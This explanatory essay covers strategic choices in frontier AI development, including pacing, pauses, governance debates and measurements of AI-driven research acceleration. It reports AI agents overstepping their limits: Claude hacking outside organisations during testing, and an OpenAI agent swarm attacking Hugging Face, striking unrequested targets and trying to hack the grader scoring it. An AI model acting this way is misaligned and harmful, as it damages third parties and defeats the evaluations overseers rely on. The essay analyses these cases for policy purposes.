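# Strategic choices in AI development and how they became practical decisions

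## What are the strategic choices in building AI, and how were they debated at first?

Companies build their most capable AI systems in a few large, expensive steps, and before each one someone must decide whether to go ahead and on what terms. Some of these decisions are strategic choices, meaning they change which later outcomes and decisions remain possible. For example, a company that publishes a model's learned parameters cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Other decisions are ordinary business, such as the price of a chatbot, which a company can change the next month if it gets it wrong.

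Philosophers and a small number of computer scientists argued about these choices for roughly a decade before developers had to make many of them. They had no system like today's to examine. Much of the vocabulary used in late 2026 comes from their debate.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a 2024 interview that this stage alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. People then score the model's answers, and the company trains the model further towards answers that score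 well. Amodei said the outcome was hard to predict and that a model's "intelligence" and "personality" shift from one version to the next.

That is one reason the company next tests the model, with its staff and outside groups looking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Testing has its own hazards once a model can work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

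A company's staff can use a model before its public release, including for research on its successor. If AI systems come to do that research themselves, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A law that applied only to release would not cover any of this work. Amodei has therefore proposed that companies assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

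The company decides first at every stage, and often alone. Investors influence decisions early because they pay for the chips. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The chip supplier is also involved early, because nobody can pretrain a frontier model without advanced processors. Nvidia is the leading maker of these processors. The US government restricts which chips may go to China, and members of both parties in Congress want tighter export controls, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

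The US government has less control over the later stages. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Bills before Congress would go further. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other cosponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

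### Five choices

The strategic choices at these stages are how fast to build AI, what kind of system to build, how open to be, how many projects there should be and who should own them, and under what conditions to proceed.

The plainest strategic choice is how fast to develop AI. Deliberately moderating when AI of a given capability arrives, without necessarily stopping, is now called pacing. A pause halts training or deployment above some level, for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it would wait longer if safety work had not gone well enough by then. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve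 months ahead of Chinese models. It is hard to know how investors reacted. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that Monday, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday night, quite possibly after trading had ended.

A developer also chooses what kind of system to build, such as a tool for one job, a general assistant, or an agent with wide freedom to act. Legislators can try to ban a kind of system. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. According to WLRN, their summary uses a lower threshold, covering systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities".

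A developer can openly release a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run and modify it, or guard them. Anthropic guards its weights. Mathur reports that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal, and that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithms.

So far, the market has mostly decided who should own AI projects and how many there should be. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) interprets the bill as allowing the department to nationalise the technology if it judges certain disasters probable enough. The libertarian magazine objects that fewer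 people will advance the technology if the state can take over any company whose product turns out too good.

Conditions for proceeding are what a developer must show before taking the next step. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI applied its condition at the final stage, after the model was finished.

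The choices constrain one another. Anthropic's new schedule has a safety condition, so its pace depends on what the company can show by January. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how fast the model spreads and under what conditions people use it, because others are now running it.

### "Whether" and "how"

Most of these choices assume that somebody will build advanced AI. Amodei (2026) defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that people used to picture AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks this picture is wrong because the odds depend on what developers and governments do. It matters how carefully a company trains a model, how it tests its safeguards, and whether it will hold the model back, voluntarily or because the law requires it, when something looks wrong. The choice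 is therefore about how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and because many actors are able to build it, Amodei thinks the "how" matters enormously.

He does answer the question of whether to build AI. He considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The whole programme of building carefully therefore rests on an empirical belief about safety, held by someone who runs a company whose business depends on it.

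Casar replied the same night that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. Part of his disagreement with Amodei comes from how broadly each defines the subject. A ban on superintelligence answers the question of whether to build superintelligence, but it is also a choice about how to develop AI as a whole.

### Bostrom's strategic picture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a fuller defence of the claim that people can steer a technology they cannot stop. The book's next-to-last chapter discusses strategy in general. Bostrom wanted to know what anyone could usefully do in advance about the "control problem", which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend.

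Bostrom began with a common objection, that blocking research achieves nothing because somebody will build any technology that is feasible. He observed that scientists rarely reason this way when a government offers to increase their funding. He allowed that the objection can make sense from a national point of view. If an invention brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country but a larger harm to everybody, and the harm will come anyway, the country may as well collect the benefit. He then granted his opponents' strongest premise, that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability it can, so long as research continues. But he argued that people can still influence when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

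He concluded from this that we should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. He called this principle differential technological development. On this view, funding, regulation and individual research careers are all ways to change the order in which technologies arrive.

It is not always obvious which dangerous technology should be developed first. Bostrom compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which he also thought could be catastrophic. A well-controlled superintelligence could manage the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help control superintelligence. As an invented example, if nanotechnology carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%, developing nanotechnology first would expose humanity to both risks, for a total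 of 24% (5% plus 20% of the remaining 95%). Developing superintelligence first would carry a total risk of 20%, because if it went well, it could then manage the risk from nanotechnology. So far, the argument favours developing superintelligence quickly.

The case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology holds only if the risk from superintelligence stays the same whenever it arrives. Bostrom thought that this risk would probably fall over several decades as researchers worked on control and institutions matured. If waiting reduces it to 10%, the total risk of the nanotechnology-first path is 14.5%, which makes that path the safer one. The dispute is therefore about how much a year of delay reduces the risk from superintelligence, compared with the other dangers humanity faces in that year.

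Bostrom called the two sides of that comparison state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, grows with the time spent in some condition. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size depends more on preparation than on speed; crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Faster progress lowers state risks by shortening humanity's exposure to them, but it may raise step risks by cutting preparation short. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of an ordinary decade to be low, so he thought a decade's delay would add little risk. Anyone who thinks the world has since become more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI should expect delay to add more risk than he estimated.

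Bostrom was less sure that preparation depends on calendar time. He thought years matter for problems that yield only to experience, while the quality of the thinking matters more for problems that yield to insight. He put the control problem mostly in the second group, with a small role for trial and error. Allan Dafoe notes in *AI Governance* that safety researchers who once relied on thought experiments have increasingly built experimental programmes around existing systems. By Bostrom's own test, time matters for a problem on which people make progress by experiment, so this shift counts somewhat against his view of the control problem.

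Bostrom's main example of progress with both benefits and risks was computer hardware. He argued that faster chips would bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time for control research. They would also favour brute-force methods that people understand poorly, and make a sudden jump in ability more likely. An early superintelligence might remove other dangers, but on balance he thought faster hardware undesirable, though he doubted that anyone had much influence over it. The chip export controls of 2026 suggest that governments have at least some influence over who gets it.

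Two further complications remain relevant. First, technologies can be coupled, so that work on one tends to produce another. Bostrom's example was whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which some people hoped would be safer than AI designed from scratch. He warned that a push towards emulation might instead produce half-understood AI that imitates parts of the brain, which could be worse than either. Second, some arguments try to anticipate how people will react. If society prepares for a danger only once a large research effort is under way, someone who fears the danger might want the research to start at once. Bostrom described this reasoning without endorsing it, and doubted that it was healthy for people to try to manage one another's reactions.

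Some of the disagreement over pace is moral, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how fast to go. Bostrom argued that if future generations count equally with the living, even small reductions in the risk of extinction can justify long delays. But almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well might extend their lives, which favours speed if only existing people count.

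Bostrom favoured broad collaboration over rival projects, which he expected to cut back on safety for fear of losing a race. He thought an agreement to share the gains would be easiest to reach early, while nobody knew who would win. But formal joint research might speed up the technology, so for the time being he proposed only a norm that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. A company could adopt a version of this norm at almost no cost by promising to distribute profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. His later slides advised "openness for now" together with the ability to stop sharing, because openness shrinks the leader's margin for extra safety work (Bostrom, in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*).

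### A defence that comes early or late

A small calculation shows why order can matter more than speed. Suppose someone invents an AI tool that can break into hospital software. Without a defence, there is a 10% chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Once hospitals have installed the defence the chance falls to 1%, and installation takes a year however fast the research goes. (The figures are again invented.)

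If researchers invent the defence a year before the attack, hospitals finish installing it on the day the attack appears. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If researchers invent the defence a year after the attack, hospitals are exposed for two years, and the chance is 1 − (0.9² × 0.99⁸), or 25.3%.

If all research ran twice as fast, the gap between the two inventions would shrink to six months in either case, but installation would still take a year.

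| Order of arrival | Years exposed, original pace | Ten-year risk | Years exposed, doubled pace | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence first | 0 | 9.6% | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Attack first | 2 | 25.3% | 1.5 | 21.6% |

The same acceleration increases the risk if the defence comes before the threat and reduces it if the defence comes after. Changing the order shifts the risk by nearly 16 percentage points at the original pace, while doubling the pace shifts it by about four. Different figures would change the size of these effects, but the direction depends only on installation not speeding up along with invention. Bostrom pointed out that nothing of substance would change if literally everything accelerated together.

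The choice is harder in practice because the same AI capability can serve both defence and attack. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a scale Amodei calls typical of AI-driven searches for flaws across the industry. An attacker with an equally capable model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. A developer can hardly build the defensive capability without the offensive one, but it can let defenders use the model first.

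### AI governance as a field

Bostrom mostly asked what a well-meaning decision-maker should prefer, while admitting that no such person controls the world. Dafoe's chapter, which opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, starts from the people and institutions that actually decide. Dafoe defines AI governance descriptively as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Dafoe also uses the term for the hope that these will promote decisions that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. The descriptive definition includes company policies and professional norms as well as acts of government, so it covers both Anthropic's delay and a bill in Congress.

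Dafoe groups the extreme risks into four clusters. AI could deepen inequality and strengthen authoritarian rule. It could make war between great powers more likely, for instance by letting crises escalate faster than people can manage. Developers could fail to control AI or to align it, that is, to make its aims and conduct match what they and its users intend. Finally, competition could lead people to sacrifice safety and other things they value in order to keep up. This last risk requires no malice or technical error, since each developer may be acting sensibly given what the others do.

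Dafoe also places AI among the general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, which feed into many activities and make further inventions possible. Judging by history, such technologies tend to bring growth, painful shifts in wealth and power, resistance from those who stand to lose, and rivalry between states. Their peaceful and military uses are usually difficult to separate, which makes arms control especially hard. Bostrom's principle of differential development, that funders should favour protective technologies, does not account for these difficulties. With a technology this general, there may be no clear way to tell which ones are protective, and those who stand to lose from the choice will resist it. Dafoe concludes that addressing the worst dangers of great-power competition may eventually require strong global institutions, and that building them would be an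 unprecedented challenge.

Machine-learning researchers still regarded broadly human-level AI as fairly distant. The survey that Dafoe cites gave a median chance of 8% that it would arrive within a decade and 22% within two. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum post in circulation by February 2023, shows how views were changing. Its author had thought high-level strategy largely intractable because the important quantities lay too far in the future to estimate, but the success of ever larger language models had made timelines of five to ten years plausible and forecasting easier. The post estimated that hundreds of people were working on alignment, while fewer than 20 were mainly trying to fit the strategic questions together. Forecasts were still uncertain. In the comments, the author first estimated that it would take a year or two to go from unremarkable systems to AI that controls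 the world, then widened the range to anything from six months to 15 years.

### The pause letter of March 2023

A few weeks later, one of these strategic questions reached the general public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

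During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers were to build up regulators, liability rules and systems for tracking large stocks of compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. Other AI research could continue. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to seek independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute, and replied, "That point is now".

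All five choices appear in the letter in some form, but it is least specific about the details a regulator would need. It gives no measure of what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, no method for verifying a pause, and no plan for what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed the open letter at first, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

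No company paused. Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter*, an assessment for the Institute one year later, that developers had if anything sped up, with vast new investment in infrastructure. He pointed instead to political action: a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a British summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the European Parliament's passage of the EU AI Act. We can't tell from the sequence alone how much of this the letter caused. The claim in Axios six months after the letter is more modest and easier to believe: the letter made it normal to express deep fears about AI in public, and the debate that followed deepened public unease.

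Three years later, the Internet Governance Project's sceptical *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) observed that AI had spread and improved, while humanity had survived and US unemployment was 4.3%. That is a fair point against anyone who predicted quick ruin, but it has less force against the letter, whose signatories gave no date for a disaster. They argued that developers were training systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control.

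By 2024, Aguirre had shifted some of his emphasis from how fast to develop AI to what kind to build, arguing that narrow, controllable AI could deliver the promised benefits without ever larger and more opaque models. The Institute's next big petition, the Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, made a similar shift, replacing the earlier six-month limit with conditions. The statement, which has drawn 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

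## What turned these questions into practical decisions?

When the 2023 pause letter appeared, an obvious question was what developers would do with the extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that this question had no good answer then but has one now.

That September, Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study those behaviours in them. He compared trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

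Two recent developments had convinced Amodei that the time was needed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. And in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance.

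Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could do far more harm. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others may find that forecast too dramatic, but the incident itself is harder to dismiss. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers it irrelevant whether such hacks come from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. For a developer deciding whether to run the next test, he is right, because the developer lost control of its agents in either case.

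### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei's argument works best for technical research. But the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted to use their six months to build up regulators, auditors and liability rules, which takes years but doesn't require a dangerous model to experiment on. Amodei is now asking for independent evaluators inside companies, common safety standards and coordination between governments. If people had started on these in 2023, more of them would presumably exist now.

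Supporters of the letter can also argue that agreement has become harder to reach, since Bostrom expected it to be easiest while nobody knew who would win. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) reports that critics of the proposal, including the investor David Sacks, quickly questioned Amodei's motives. They would have had less reason to do so if the proposal had come from a company with no lead to protect.

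Waiting for better models to study also has no obvious end point. Researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's, so somebody could use the same argument to postpone action again. Amodei needs to show that the behaviour worth studying has already appeared. The July incident is good evidence that some of it has.

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people need much information before they stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeats a comparison he first made in September, in which someone is driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. Amodei would have the driver slow to about 50 km/h, while Häggström would have them stop. On this view, not knowing where the danger lies is a reason to stop, and was as good a reason in 2023 as it is now. The comparison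 leaves out what makes the decision difficult for Amodei, who thinks that the journey has great benefits and that other drivers will carry on.

However, rules written in 2023 could easily have been bad. Legislators working from such a vague letter would probably have said little about swarms of agents, since nobody had yet seen one misbehave.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

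Collingridge thought control was still possible, even though forecasts would usually fail. He recommended decisions that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake. This approach shifts attention from predicting AI's effects to asking which choices people will still be able to reverse.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) described a similar dilemma for AI policy. Regulators may write bad rules and hold back progress if they act before they understand the risks, but mature research on those risks might take decades, and waiting for it may leave the public exposed to serious danger. He therefore suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with early versions of products. Policymakers could encourage this instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

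Karnofsky's approach fits Collingridge's advice well, because early commitments are easy to correct. This is also a weakness when a company corrects its own commitments, because under competitive pressure it can weaken a rule as easily as improve it.

### What deployment adds

Once many people use a model, its developer learns things that no test would have shown, but the model also becomes harder to change. When users protested at losing the "personality" of GPT-4, OpenAI learned that they had become attached to a product it wanted to replace. O'Reilly reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called such changes in personality "a whole new switching cost".

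Revenue gives a company a stronger reason to keep developing more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. At the third-quarter rate, that is nearly twelve years of revenue. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money and will not have to pay everything at once, but it is hard to see how it could meet those commitments without much higher sales, which presumably require more capable models. A slowdown that would have cost a small research company little in 2023 could now threaten supplier contracts and shareholders' savings.

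Deployment also attracts rivals. Karpf describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His remedy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes in his second essay that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

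The developers have become dependent on AI as well. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, but a company that had to stop using its own models would have to reorganise nearly everything its engineers do.

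### The staff letter

One way to deal with the Collingridge dilemma is to build the means of control before deciding whether to use them. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter with this aim (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter has since grown to 1,386 signatories.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and there are no tools for coordinating a slowdown internationally. The letter's one request is that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

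The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helps explain the breadth of support. People who disagree about whether AI is now moving too fast can still agree that somebody should be able to slow it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

Signatories explained in comments what they thought the letter was for. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, wrote that the tools must exist "before we need them". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing that coordination before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could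 make things worse.

The 2023 signatories were mostly asking other people to stop. Many of the 2026 signatories would be subject to the system they are requesting and can see unpublished research, which makes their warning more credible. But they also work for companies that might welcome a government scheme that bound their competitors.

### Measuring the acceleration

Whether the tools are urgent depends partly on how quickly AI is improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI itself. Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models.

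METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given rate of success. METR defines length as the time a skilled person would need, which puts very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined tasks that take a person a few seconds with research problems that might take an expert eight hours. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than 16 hours.

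These tasks are tidier than most work because METR must be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared time-horizon forecasts with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, and found that AI handled far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job people can give an AI. It does not show that progress is slow, and Naam calls the capabilities impressive.

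Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in research directly with an index. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Anthropic did the rating itself and it takes judgement to decide whether Claude "led" research that humans supervised. But an increase this large in six months probably reflects a real change.

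An outside check followed in November by METR, whose researchers Anthropic had allowed to see internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

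Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because making individuals faster does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).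 That may be a good reason for the redactions, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's earlier finding was more cautious. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's higher figure partly reflects newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observes that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump.

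The two findings are closer than they look. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below two. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that definition.

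According to Infobae, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's data on the pace of progress arrive late, so the company might not recognise a large acceleration until after it had happened. This is Collingridge's problem on a scale of months, since even the people with the best information could get it too late to act.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of speed is far short of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by examining whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and compute.

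The central quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets a company train an equally capable AI system with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, but more often they make them harder because researchers have already used up the simple ideas. Greater efficiency also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements.

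The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. To find the strength of the indirect route, they multiply its two steps. Acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.8, and the effect of capability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.8. AI contributes a lot to research in this case, but progress gradually slows unless the company adds more people or chips. If AI becomes a better researcher and the effect of capability on research rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total becomes 1.04, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

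This explains why automating all AI research might not cause an explosion. The difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Research could also run short of something that AI cannot supply, such as compute for experiments, good data or human judgement. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, its efficiency can at most double. AI might therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easy gains run out.

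Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Using public data, they estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents was 9%. They concluded that the loop is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger, and that self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible under their model.

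Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion the same month, estimating that the loop had between a tenth and a fifth of the strength needed for a runaway process. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong. Both analyses imply that no runaway process had begun by September. Their disagreement about how close one is matters more for policy, because a gap of 1.7 times might close within a few generations of models, while a gap of five or ten times could last much longer. Both estimates are uncertain, partly because they depend on how much compute companies use to run AI as a researcher, and companies don't publish that figure.

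METR's November finding weakens one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. It does not settle the disagreement, because Anthropic was adding compute and staff throughout, so a measured doubling could happen with or without a self-sustaining loop. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports the objection that spending on compute is growing faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's confident statement covers only training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. More chips for experiments could explain part of the speedup, and METR's much less certain figure of 80% allows for that.

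Companies also have a slower feedback loop through their customers. Better models bring in revenue, which buys the compute to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI firms. Revenue therefore contributes to the speed of AI development as well as making a slowdown costly.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known general case against urgency is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and accept that such technologies transform societies. But they deny that AI is best understood as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent being, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

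Their argument depends on the gap between building a working model and changing the world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides this process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage needs feedback from the later ones, so a laboratory cannot rush through the sequence alone. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, but that score was little evidence of whether it could practise law.

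*Lab vs. Life* illustrates the difference with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for about 20 years and, at the time of writing, still did not offer trips on motorways or in snow, because Waymo had to prove every improvement on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable uses of AI to resemble driving more than chess.

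They have since defended the position in several essays and are also writing a book. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers common misunderstandings and compares their view with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid takeoff. Narayanan cited OpenAI's usage figures to show how slowly people take up new abilities. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. He does not expect recursive self-improvement, if it happens at all, to be an exception.

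However, AI research might resemble chess, because a program can often check within hours whether a new training method lowers costs. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith relates an argument by the writer Dwarkesh Patel that AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to producing major results. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a middle case, in which AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms and at other easily checked work but advances much more slowly elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's view could then hold for the economy but not for AI laboratories.

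Slow adoption also gives little protection against harm that doesn't depend on customers using the technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any business had reorganised itself around them. The four stages describe how useful applications spread, but a dangerous capability can do damage at the first stage.

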